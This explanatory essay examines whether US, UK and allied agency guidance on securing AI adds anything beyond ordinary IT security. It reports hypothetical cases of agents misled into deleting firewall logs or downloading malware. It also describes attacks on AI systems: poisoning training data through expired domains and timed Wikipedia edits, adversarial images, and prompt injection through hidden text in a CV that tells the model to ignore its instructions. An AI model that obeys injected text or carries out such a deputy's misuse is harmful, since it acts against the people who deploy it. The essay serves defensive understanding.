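# How much of national agency AI security guidance is specific to AI

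## The agencies' documents and what "AI-specific" can mean

National cyber security agencies advise companies and government departments on keeping attackers out of their computer systems. Since November 2023, the agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom and their allies have jointly published guidance on securing artificial intelligence (AI), which includes chatbots, image classifiers, fraud detectors and newer programs that carry out tasks on their own. Readers disagree about how much of the guidance is specific to AI and how much would apply to any computer system.

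Five agencies signed all of the main documents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency that helps federal departments and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, defend their networks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence service that describes its field as cryptology, which covers both foreign signals intelligence and cyber security (NSA, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC). New Zealand's agency, also called the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of the country's Government Communications Security Bureau.

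### The four main documents

The series begins with *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (the 2023 guidelines), which Britain's NCSC published with CISA in November 2023. Twenty-three organisations from 18 countries signed them, and outside contributors included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidelines are mainly for providers, meaning organisations that develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service, including those that build on somebody else's model. They cover the system's design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. CISA stressed at the release that the advice applies to all types of AI system, not only the most advanced.

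The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (the 2024 deployment guidance) came next, in April 2024. The NSA wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run an AI system that somebody else designed, especially in high-threat, high-value environments. It expressly excludes organisations that only use an AI service run by another company, such as a firm whose staff type questions into a commercial chatbot.

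In May 2025 most of the same agencies followed with the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), hereafter the 2025 data guidance. It is intended for organisations that use AI in their daily operations: defence contractors, owners of national security systems, US federal agencies and infrastructure operators. It covers the data used to train and run AI systems and focuses on three risks: an unreliable data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and data drift, in which the inputs a system receives gradually diverge from its training data.

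The latest of the four is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the 2026 agent guidance), which ASD's ACSC published on 1 May 2026 with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. It covers AI that takes actions, and is written for developers, vendors, and the government bodies, infrastructure operators and companies that use such systems. The agencies advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also append a list of ordinary cyber security prerequisites for installing an agent.

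All four documents are voluntary. The agencies describe their advice as recommendations, suggestions and best practices, and set no penalties for ignoring it. CISA's notice about the data guidance, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages the intended readers to review it. In the 2023 guidelines and the 2024 deployment guidance, the agencies add that not every item will suit every organisation, and leave readers to match the advice to their own uses and likely attackers.

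The agencies have kept publishing since May 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC issued its own advice on agents in August. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, is a national edition of the joint agent guidance. Newer American documents can be hard to find under the name "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a presidential order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "superintelligence" instead, and the NSA's October guidance on incidents during training and testing uses "SI" throughout.

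### Ordinary security

To judge what is new in this advice, one needs a picture of what is old. Five measures will do:

- **Multifactor authentication:** users log in with a password plus something else, such as a hardware key, so a thief who has only the password gets nowhere.
- **Patching:** administrators install the vendor's fixes for known flaws before attackers can exploit them.
- **Network segmentation:** engineers divide a network into zones with firewalls between them, so an intruder on the receptionist's computer cannot simply walk into the customer database.
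- **Least privilege:** each person and each program gets only the access that the job requires.
- **Logging:** systems keep a record of who did what, from which defenders can spot an attack or reconstruct it afterwards.

Measures like these are conventional controls, meaning that agencies already recommended them for systems without AI. Some are so basic that Australia's agency teaches them to the general public. Its website has introductory pages on multifactor authentication, software updates and backups, next to sections for small businesses and seniors.

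In the United States, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintain the Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs), a minimum set of practices that they recommend to every organisation. The 2024 deployment guidance gives the code of the matching goal after many of its recommendations, including 2.H for phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, 2.F for network segmentation and 2.T for log collection. Each code shows that the agencies themselves have tied a piece of AI advice to a baseline that is not specific to AI.

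### What is different about a model

In the 2023 guidelines, "AI" means machine learning. Programmers of conventional software write the rules that a computer follows. In machine learning, they write a procedure that extracts patterns from examples and produces a model, which makes predictions or decisions about new cases. An attacker can therefore target the examples, the new cases or the model itself.

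An *adversarial input* is an input crafted to make a model give a wrong or harmful output. The attacker changes only the input, not the model. One case the NCSC and its partners mention is an input that exploits data preparation, such as image resizing. Many image classifiers shrink a picture before they analyse it. An attacker who knows how the shrinking works can arrange the pixels so that a person sees one thing in the full-size picture, while the model receives only a small copy that shows something else.

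*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from in order to change its later behaviour. The NSA's joint guidance describes a cheap way to do this. Some large collections of training images, such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M, consist of links to pictures on other people's websites. When a site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses, and anyone who downloads the collection afterwards trains on the replacements. Enough domains for an effective attack often cost about $1,000, and for COYO-700M as little as $60. Wikipedia is vulnerable to a similar attack because it publishes a copy of its text twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before the copy is made, and the copy keeps the false version even if volunteers correct the live page minutes later. According to one analysis cited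 in the guidance, this method could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

*Prompt injection* affects large language models, the models behind chatbots, which take in text and continue it. The developer of an application usually combines instructions to the model and material for it to work on into a single text, called a prompt. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats something in the material as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C on the NCSC's blog, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has changed what the recruiter's software does without having access to it. Specialists call this *indirect* prompt injection because the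 text arrives in a document, an email or a web page instead of coming from the user.

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files, so an intruder who copies those files from a company's server can run the model on other hardware without paying for the computing power, data and research that went into training it.

An *agent* is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools, such as email or a company's file system, with limited human intervention. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches on company devices and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider who is not allowed to delete the firewall logs asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up those logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it does, and the evidence in the logs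 is lost. Security engineers have an older name for this pattern, the *confused deputy*, in which someone without high privileges tricks a component that has them into using those privileges on their behalf.

### Three senses of "AI-specific"

When people argue over whether the guidance is specific to AI, they may be talking about threats, assets or controls. An **AI-specific threat** is an attack that exploits how a model learns or processes input, such as data poisoning or prompt injection. An **AI-specific asset** is something worth protecting that only AI systems have, such as model weights. An **AI-specific control** is a protective measure with no counterpart in other software.

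Often only one or two of the threat, the asset and the precaution are specific to AI. ASD's ACSC and its partners mention a phishing email containing a malicious prompt that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The threat is AI-specific, but the infected computer is an ordinary asset, and one sensible precaution, denying the agent permission to install anything, is just least privilege.

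Stolen weights show the opposite combination, a new asset protected mostly by familiar measures. A payroll system has no file that embodies months of training. The NSA and its co-authors call weights a particularly critical component and give them their own heading in the 2024 deployment guidance. Most of their recommendations would be familiar to a bank that guards its cryptographic keys. They advise organisations to limit access to a small group of privileged users and require two of them to act together. Organisations should also encrypt the files and keep the encryption keys in a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device. The weights should be stored in a separate, highly restricted part of the network, with unneeded hardware connections switched off.

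The NCSC and its partners point out that someone who can query a model may be able to reconstruct what it does, or the data behind it, from its answers. The attacker doesn't need to break in or touch the files, and may look like an ordinary customer who makes many queries. The 2023 guidelines recommend controls on the query interface, and the 2024 deployment guidance advises that it return no more data than the task requires. Here both the threat and the asset are specific to AI, although the advice to disclose as little as possible is again an old one.

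How much of this guidance is specific to AI depends on whether one counts assets or controls. Everything under the heading on model weights concerns an AI-specific asset, but most of the controls listed there are conventional. Both counts are correct, so two people can read the same page and come away with opposite impressions of it.

### The replacement test

The replacement test makes it easier to sort recommendations by control. A recommendation passes, and counts as a conventional control, if it still makes sense with "web application" (an online shop, say) in place of "AI system" and was already standard advice.

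The NSA's 2024 deployment guidance advises engaging outside experts for audits and penetration testing of AI systems that are ready to deploy. A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner commissions to find its weak points. The advice would still make sense if "web applications" replaced "AI systems", and companies have long bought such tests for their websites, so by this measure the recommendation is not specific to AI.

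The NCSC and its partners suggest that developers consider adversarial training when they choose a model. Developers who use it produce adversarial inputs and train the model on them together with the right answers, so that it learns to resist that kind of manipulation. The advice becomes meaningless if the model is replaced with the checkout page of an online shop, which runs on rules that a programmer wrote and has no training phase.

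Some cases are less clear. The NSA and its co-authors also recommend validating and sanitising all input data, partly to keep out prompt injection. As worded, this passes the test easily, since web developers have checked what users type into forms for decades. But a date field can reject everything except a date, and it is hard to see an equivalent rule for a CV in free prose. The test can establish that a measure is old, but not that it works as well on a model as it did on a form. It also can't establish that an old measure is unnecessary, since an unpatched AI server is as easy to break into as any other unpatched server.

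Critics say most of the guidance repeats ordinary IT security in AI vocabulary. The agencies answer that AI systems are software, so ordinary security has to come first. Some of their own specialists, including David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argue that machine learning has flaws that ordinary security cannot remove.

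## The criticism that the guidance repeats ordinary IT security

This criticism appeared a day after the 2023 guidelines, in SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023). Its writer called the guidelines a curious collection of common-sense suggestions that restated "long-held general security precepts" and fleshed out current practice for AI. One example was technical debt, the shortcuts engineers take to ship a product sooner and have to fix later. Every software company has some, and the agencies' own paragraph on it begins by comparing AI to any other software system. The writer concluded that the 20-page document was the barest outline of what technology managers need to do.

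Two practitioners quoted in TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say* were also unimpressed. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at AppOmni, welcomed the attention to AI but found the guidelines "still pretty vague in applications of practical actions". Chris Hughes, chief security advisor at Endor Labs, thought they would help organisations that had not started with AI and didn't know where to begin, but said they weren't very helpful for those that already had decent security. Hughes was also a fellow at CISA, which co-published the guidelines, so he had no obvious reason to criticise them.

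Others made the same observation more mildly. Duo's *New AI Guidelines Focus on Safety and Security of Models, Data* describes typical advice on secure application development with some AI-specific additions, such as controls against abuse of a model's query interface. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *UK's NCSC Publishes "The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development"* calls some of the advice "pretty basic, but still important". Resilient Cyber's *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development* goes through the guidance item by item and traces several recommendations to their origins. It matches the advice to keep track of AI assets to a long-standing entry in the CIS Critical Security Controls, a widely used list of basic defences, and traces the division of duties between provider and user to cloud computing. The commentary is friendly and judges the approach comprehensive overall.

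The guidelines' sponsors did not present them as a breakthrough. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, endorsed them in the NCSC's announcement as a "common sense path". The warmest reactions, which TechRepublic collected, came from vendors. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace called the guidelines a welcome blueprint and Georges Anidjar of the data-management company Informatica called them a significant step, but neither claimed that the advice was new.

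The strongest version of the critics' case is roughly that a company that already keeps an inventory of its systems, restricts access, vets its suppliers and rehearses its response to a break-in learns little from being advised to do the same for AI. When the guidelines cover a threat that is new to the company's security team, such as an attacker who reconstructs a model by querying it, the agencies recommend controls to detect and prevent the attack but do not name any. On this view, the team learns that the problem exists but has to work out the solution itself.

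### Reactions to the later documents

Hughes, Thacker and the trade press were discussing the 2023 guidelines, but their objection applies at least as well to the 2024 deployment guidance, because the NSA and its co-authors tie so much of it to the CPGs.

The criticism applies less well to the 2025 data guidance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the aim as keeping the data behind AI models secure, trustworthy and resistant to tampering. Banks want the same for their records, but falsified training data can change how a model treats everyone, while a falsified bank record does not change how the bank's software treats other customers.

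The agencies made the critics' point themselves in their 2026 agent guidance. Their central message, according to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, is that agents do not require an entirely new security discipline. By contrast, the analyst firm Forrester argues in *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies' Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* that existing security frameworks are not sufficient for agents. It says that general guidance has "inherent limits" and that AEGIS, its own framework of 39 controls, supplies the missing "how".

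Forrester offers its clients sessions on AEGIS, so it has an interest in finding a gap. It also overstates its evidence by treating a passage about methods for testing agents as an admission about general guidance. The agencies describe those methods as sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly representative of real deployments. Still, Thacker complained in 2023 about the same gap between naming a problem and explaining how to fix it.

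Some criticism is about what the guidance omits. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This objection could apply even if the playbook were entirely original.

### Not new, not precise, not binding

Reactions to the 2023 guidelines mix three separate complaints: that the advice is old, that it is vague, and that nobody has to follow it. TechFinitive's article suggests that immature regulation left the NCSC open to the charge of vagueness, but laws can be vague too. If a parliament enacted the 2023 sentence about applying "appropriate access controls" to models and data, companies would have to obey it but would know no more than they do now about what it required.

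Advice that repeats ordinary IT security can still be precise. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents authenticate their calls to each other and to other services with mutual transport layer security, a protocol in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. An engineer can implement this and an auditor can check it, although engineers were already using it between ordinary programs long before anyone connected a language model to them.

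Advice can also be new but vague. The same agencies tell developers to use "semantic analysis" to detect malicious instructions and to validate context so that the system interprets intent correctly before it acts. An online shop does not need either measure, because its checkout page does not interpret intent. But the agencies specify no method or acceptable error rate, so two developers could build very different safeguards and both claim to have complied.

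A few items are new and fairly precise, so the only remaining complaint is that they are voluntary. One concerns the descriptions that tell an agent what each of its tools does. The agencies say that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they advise developers to write all descriptions in a consistent format and avoid persuasive language. This advice fails the replacement test because a conventional program calls the function its programmer specified, regardless of how the alternatives are described. Developers could follow the advice right away, but they face no penalty for ignoring it.

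Hughes pressed the point about penalties hardest. In Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules*, he said he thought the 2023 guidelines used the word "should" 51 times, and that people under commercial pressure tend not to do what they are not required to do. The word actually appears fewer than 20 times, because the agencies write most recommendations as descriptions of a reader who already complies ("You apply good infrastructure security principles"). He is right that the guidelines are voluntary, but he also thought regulation could be bureaucratic and shut out younger companies. Voluntary advice could still gain some force if a regulator or a court treated it as the standard for reasonable security.

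The criticism that the guidance is vague and the criticism that it repeats ordinary IT security call for different remedies, which can conflict. An agency could make its guidance less vague by adding detail, including detail about old measures, but the document would then be longer and contain even more familiar material. If the agency cut the old measures only to be original, it might be left with a few pages of vague advice on problems that researchers have not solved.

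### The argument from repetition

Setting aside precision and legal force, the charge of repetition comes down to this argument:

1. Most of the actions that the agencies recommend were already standard.
2. Repeating a standard action under a new name adds no protection.
3. The repetition hides the few items that are new.
4. So a competent security team learns little.

The agencies come close to conceding that most of the actions in the first two documents were already standard. The NCSC and its partners write that the 2023 guidelines align closely with two earlier guides to secure software development, the NCSC's own and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. To protect a model from direct access, they recommend "implementing standard cyber security best practices" and elaborate mainly on checksums and signatures for the files. In the 2024 deployment guidance, the NSA and its co-authors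 tell readers that the security requirements for IT environments also apply to AI systems. Their paragraph on staff training covers strong passwords and phishing and does not mention AI. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which addresses agents that take significant actions nobody instructed, NIST, NSA and CISA still say that they build on existing best practice, and they cite NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework throughout.

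These admissions are slightly weaker evidence than they seem. Guidance can align with an older framework without copying it, and even the CPG codes are a loose guide. The NSA and its co-authors attach code 2.E both to two-person control over model weights and to running models in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a malicious program can do little harm, but goal 2.E is titled "Separating User and Privileged Accounts", which describes neither. Both measures are old, but the code doesn't show that CISA's recommended minimum for everyone included them. The claim holds for 2023 and 2024 if "standard" means known to security professionals, but it is less certain if "standard" means already expected of every organisation.

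Repeating an ordinary security measure adds no protection where a company already applies it to its AI systems. But a company can have a good rule and not apply it to its AI. For example, a company that patches its other systems may miss a server on which a research group has set up a model. The NSA and its co-authors plainly have this problem in mind when they tell departments outside IT that deploy or run AI systems to work with the IT service and confirm that the environment meets the organisation's standards.

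Some of the guidance applies a familiar measure to a risk that is less well known. The 2023 guidelines advise scanning and isolating imported models and treating their weights as untrusted code. Every security team knows not to run programs from unknown sources, but fewer people would guess that a file of model weights can contain instructions that run on the computer that loads it. A data scientist who downloads ready-made models may load such files several times a week. By the replacement test, scanning and isolation are conventional controls, but the warning about where to use them is still useful.

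So the claim that repetition adds no protection is false as a general rule. Its defenders can still cite Hughes's point about incentives, since a reminder protects nobody unless somebody acts on it. The examples above show how repetition could help, but not that any company patched a server because it read the guidance.

In the 2024 deployment guidance, by the NSA and others, the repetition of ordinary security advice hides what is new. The guidance mentions prompt injection in a parenthesis, as an example of bad input, at the end of a recommendation to validate and sanitise all data. That recommendation appears under the heading "Secure exposed APIs" (interfaces through which programs communicate). The 2023 guidelines are a little better, since the introduction names prompt injection and data poisoning as new kinds of attack, but the defences are harder to find. Adversarial training is an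 example in a list of things to consider when choosing a model, and the detection of adversarial inputs is something that input logging "could include", listed after compliance and audit.

Readers can still find the AI-specific advice, however. Writers for Duo and SiliconANGLE, working to a deadline, both picked out adversarial machine learning from the 2023 text. The 2026 agent guidance is better organised, because ASD's ACSC and its partners put ordinary prerequisites, such as least privilege and strong authentication, in the appendix. The separation is imperfect. The appendix also recommends designing systems so that operators can detect signs of deception, which is not routine for ordinary software, and the main text includes many conventional controls. Even so, a security engineer who wants to know what is different about agents can start with the main text.

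Even if most of the guidance repeats ordinary IT security, a competent team could learn something valuable from it, because the share of old advice does not determine the value of the rest. A team that already knew 45 of 50 recommendations would still learn five, and one of those might prevent a break-in.

The criticism also depends on what "competent" means. Someone can run an excellent network without knowing that an attacker can rebuild a model from its answers. The most defensible version of the criticism seems to be that an experienced team can learn about unfamiliar threats from the 2023 and 2024 documents, but will find few new measures it could put in place immediately.

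### Readers who are not security staff

The best reply to the critics is that the guidelines were also written for other readers. The NCSC and its partners urge data scientists, developers, managers, decision-makers and risk owners to read the 2023 guidelines. A data scientist may know how a model learns but not why server logs should be kept where an intruder cannot alter them. Ordinary security advice is new to such a reader. Hughes and the SiliconANGLE writer both grant that the guidelines can be useful to less experienced readers. Hughes recommends them to organisations that don't know where to start, and the SiliconANGLE writer thought they could help educate people new to AI development tools.

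The reply is weaker than it looks, because parts of the 2023 text are hard for a beginner. The agencies suggest protecting confidential data with differential privacy and homomorphic encryption but explain neither. Differential privacy adds statistical noise so that results reveal little about any one person, and homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted. A manager will probably skip that suggestion, and a security architect will probably skip the sentence about training staff. In the 2026 agent guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners label each group of practices for developers, vendors or operators. The labels sort readers by job, but an operator may be a bank with a large security department or a council with one administrator.

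The reply is weakest for the 2024 deployment guidance, which the NSA and its co-authors aimed especially at high-threat, high-value environments. Organisations in such environments should be the most likely to have decent security already, yet the agencies advise them to teach strong password management.

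## The defence that AI is software and ordinary security comes first

Two CISA officials argued that AI is software before anyone had criticised agency guidance for repeating ordinary security advice. In August 2023, three months before the first joint guidelines, Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser, complained in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that people often discuss AI as if it were mystical. They wrote that "AI is a type of software system" and that it does fancy data processing. If they are right, the guidance's overlap with ordinary IT security is deliberate.

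They list ten activities, from design and testing to handling incidents and retiring old systems, and want AI engineers to apply existing security practices to all of them. They think engineers have too often skipped these practices and built up technical debt. They recommend, for example, that programs that open model files guard against code hidden in those files. Flaws in AI products should get numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a public catalogue that lets vendors and customers check that they mean the same flaw. Suppliers should also include models and their data in the software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

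It is hard to deny that AI is software, but that alone doesn't settle how to secure it. Web browsers are software too, and they need protections that a payroll program doesn't. The defence needs two further claims: that the people and procedures protecting other software should also protect AI, and that they should deal with ordinary weaknesses before AI-specific ones. One could accept either claim without the other.

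### A single discipline

The joint documents mostly recommend securing AI with the same people and procedures as other software. In the 2024 deployment guidance, the NSA and its co-authors state that "AI systems are software systems" and advise buyers to prefer products whose developers took security seriously from the start. They also want the person responsible for an organisation's cyber security to be responsible for its AI systems.

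By 2026 the idea had its own section in the agent guidance. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks, not as a standalone discipline. They argue that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, use networks and connect to other services. The boundary between AI security and ordinary security is hard to draw in practice. For example, an intruder who steals an agent's access key and uses it to approve payments has attacked an AI system, an identity system and a finance system.

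The American agencies kept to this approach in their October 2026 playbook for rogue agents. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the playbook's ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, which are the stages of any incident plan.

Cable and Black, both CISA staff, make the same case about openly published models in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*. They want platforms that distribute models to work towards the security principles for package repositories, the sites from which programmers download reusable code. But they note that the comparison with open source software is limited, because programmers can read published source code, while someone who downloads a model's weights without its training data has little means of checking the model for vulnerabilities.

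The most detailed defence concerns testing. In November 2024 Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, argued that red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system fail, belongs within the software testing that engineers have practised for four decades. They take on three supposed differences between AI and other software:

- **AI can endanger people.** So could the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986.
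- **AI has to cope with unfamiliar conditions.** So does the software in a car's automatic brakes, which meets slick roads and unexpected pedestrians.
- **AI is unpredictable.** In 2021 a flaw in the web server NGINX meant that changing a few bytes of input could give an attacker complete control of the machine.

These examples show that ordinary software can also be dangerous and erratic, but they are weaker evidence that the same remedies will work for AI. NGINX's developers could correct the faulty code, whereas some specialists doubt that prompt injection can be fixed in a comparable way. Spring and Bawa accept that AI testers need new tools and benchmarks, but they don't think AI is different enough to justify a drastically different approach.

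Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University reach a similar conclusion in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They point out that attackers go for the weakest link, whether or not it counts as AI, and they reject proposals for separate centres to handle reports of AI flaws. They also cite a review suggesting that conventional and AI red teaming are still separate professions. None of its 69 papers on conventional red teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of its 99 papers on AI red teams described scanning or breaking into the conventional software around the model. Published papers may miss much of what commercial testers do. Still, an organisation that hands its AI to the existing security team may find that nobody there knows how to attack a model.

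Spring had heard that warning before he wrote for CISA, at a July 2022 workshop he helped organise. The workshop's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), says the participants saw no need for separate processes for AI vulnerabilities. But it cautions organisations against reassigning security staff to AI without extra training and resources.

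### Which weakness to fix first

The argument that ordinary security comes first is from Lai and Spring, who write that AI-specific problems are "primarily important if the AI-enabled software system is otherwise secure". One of their examples is an adversarial input that hides an object from security camera software.

Suppose a warehouse uses such software to raise an alarm whenever a person appears at night. A thief could avoid setting off the alarm by wearing a jacket with a pattern designed to make the model miss people, or by breaking into the server that runs the model through a known, unpatched flaw and switching the alarm off. Criminals have broken into servers for decades and can often download the tools, so the owner should patch the server before trying to defend against patterned jackets.

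The reasoning is economic. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) explains that security measures work by raising an attacker's costs, and that they cost the defender money too. Suppose the jacket would cost the thief $20,000 to develop and breaking into the server would cost $1,000. If the owner uses adversarial training to double the cost of a working jacket, the thief can still break in for $1,000. If the owner instead patches the server so that a break-in costs $50,000, the thief's cheapest option becomes the $20,000 jacket. Further spending on the server then achieves nothing against this thief, so the owner should start improving the model.

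Another reason to put ordinary security first, regardless of price, is that defences built into the model rely on the security of the machine. An intruder who controls the server can replace a hardened model or ignore its output, but a patched server resists intruders even if the classifier is poor.

With agents, the model and the computer depend on each other for security, because an agent can act on a malicious instruction, while a classifier can only return a wrong label. In the phishing email example that ASD's ACSC and its partners describe, the attacker reaches the computer through the model. An owner therefore can't finish securing the computer before starting on the model, although least privilege would limit the damage.

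The argument also assumes that attackers prefer the ordinary route. Apruzzese and colleagues report that real attackers of machine-learning systems use simple tactics, which seems to support this assumption, but a simple attack on a model need not involve breaking into anything. *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (Geller, 2026) reported in September 2026 that officials still thought simple attacks mattered far more than anything AI was doing, though they were talking about cyber threats in general.

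### Attackers who don't need to break in

The case for putting ordinary security first is weakest when an attacker needs only the access that any customer or passer-by has. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV, for example, only has to send the file. Breaking into the recruiter's network would be harder and more likely to lead to prosecution. Musser and colleagues note that much of the main US anti-hacking law depends on unauthorised access, which many attacks on AI don't require. They think other laws probably cover malicious attacks of this kind.

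Attacks like this are older than chatbots. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match and have to get it past an automated copyright detector. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss a spammer on Facebook who alters a post to try to evade the site's filters. Both attacks are simple, and patching the companies' servers better would not stop them.

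An attacker may not have to contact the victim. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that a web search can bring outside text into an agent's prompt, so the attacker can publish a page containing instructions and wait for an agent to find it.

Self-driving cars are an awkward case for Lai and Spring, who mention adversarial inputs that make cars misbehave. *SLAP* (2020) describes an attacker who points a projector at a stop sign so that a car's cameras fail to detect it. In this attack, the projector needs a line of sight to the sign, but the attacker never touches the sign or the car's computer. Taking over the car's software would probably be much harder.

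Gilmer and colleagues would object that an attacker could more easily cover the stop sign or knock it over. That is the same economic reasoning, but here the easiest attack doesn't involve a computer. The choice of attack also depends on what the attacker wants, because the projector can single out one vehicle, while a covered or fallen sign affects every driver and soon attracts attention.

Besides securing the computer and hardening the model, an owner can redesign the system around the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicised attacks and argues that such redesigns could have reduced the risk. For example, a car that also consulted a map of known stop signs would depend less on its cameras. An owner choosing only between patches and adversarial training might overlook redesign.

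### After the basics

Even where ordinary security should come first, that priority does not determine how much AI-specific advice the agencies should give. The critics' experienced team patched its servers long ago, so it already meets the condition set by Lai and Spring, and the AI-specific problems are now the important ones. Lai and Spring's argument therefore gives such readers a good reason to ask for more detail.

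In the workshop report, Musser and colleagues also insist that the many ordinary flaws in software should not distract anyone from dealing with AI vulnerabilities now. They found the government guidance of early 2023 vague and asked agencies to set concrete minimum security standards for AI. Spring co-wrote the report but, according to the report, individual authors do not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

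Some AI-specific decisions can't wait until ordinary security is in place. According to Musser and colleagues, most machine-learning libraries process images by default with functions that leave a model open to adversarial inputs. Developers can easily choose safer functions at the start, but if they switch after training, they may have to retrain much of the model.

The joint documents are less strict about order than the CISA post. In the 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and its partners want organisations to consider the new vulnerabilities "alongside" standard threats. The NSA and its partners call for defences against all relevant kinds of attack, because advanced attackers often combine several.

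Lai and Spring also concede that ordinary practices won't cover everything. They say adversarial inputs differ in practice from the problems that ordinary input validation handles, even if the two are conceptually similar. If a thief is photographed in a patterned jacket, no check of the image file will reveal anything wrong with it. It may also be unclear what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of people who wear sunglasses to make facial recognition harder.

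Data management is another exception. Lai and Spring say that it differs from expected practice for other software and that some security practices will need additions, but they don't specify any. One reason for the difference is that training data defines how a system behaves, as the NCSC and its partners observe in the 2023 guidelines. A company would therefore have to control changes to its data as carefully as changes to its code.

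Lai and Spring's most demanding suggestion is that an organisation should restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data, because attackers can sometimes extract that data from the model. Under that rule, a hospital could not offer the public a model trained on patient records.

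## The view that machine learning has flaws ordinary security cannot fix

Lai and Spring treat the flaws that ordinary practices miss as exceptions to a sound general rule. Other specialists, including some at the agencies that wrote the guidance, think that certain flaws come from the way machine learning works and that no amount of patching will remove them. Prompt injection is their best example, and David C of the NCSC explains it most clearly in his December 2025 post.

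He wrote the post for security professionals. He had noticed that many of those with web application experience saw prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, an attack on databases that engineers learned to stop years ago. He thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads them to expect the same kind of fix.

### Why SQL injection has a cure

Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose an online shop lets customers search for products by name. A careless programmer writes the first part of a command ("find every product whose name is"), attaches whatever the customer typed, and sends the result to the database as one piece of text. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name, the database carries out that fragment as part of the command. The attacker may then be able to read or change everything the shop has stored.

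A careful programmer uses a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the customer's text. The command has a placeholder for the product name, and the database interprets the command before filling the placeholder. If the customer's text contains SQL, the database searches for a product with that name and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to recognise or predict attacks, because nothing in the placeholder can become a command.

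David C also groups two other old attacks, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, in this category. In all of them, a computer runs data as if it were instructions. Engineers can stop these attacks by enforcing the separation between the two, because the computer already handles them differently.

### Why a language model has no such boundary

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The developer's instructions and the untrusted material are both in $x_1, \dots, x_t$, and the model has no placeholder for the untrusted part.

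This is why the trick in David C's recruitment example can work. If the candidate types the request for approval in white letters on a white page, a recruiter who opens the CV won't see it. But the software extracts text whatever its colour, so the model receives the recruiter's instruction, the candidate's work history and the hidden sentence as a single sequence. If the hidden sentence makes approval the most likely continuation, the model approves the candidate.

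The developer could put tags around the CV and tell the model that nothing between them is an instruction. The tags and the warning are only more tokens, so they make the model less likely to follow an instruction hidden in the CV but can't rule it out. Developers can also try to detect injections, or train the model to give priority to instructions from the intended source. In David C's view, all of these approaches try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one.

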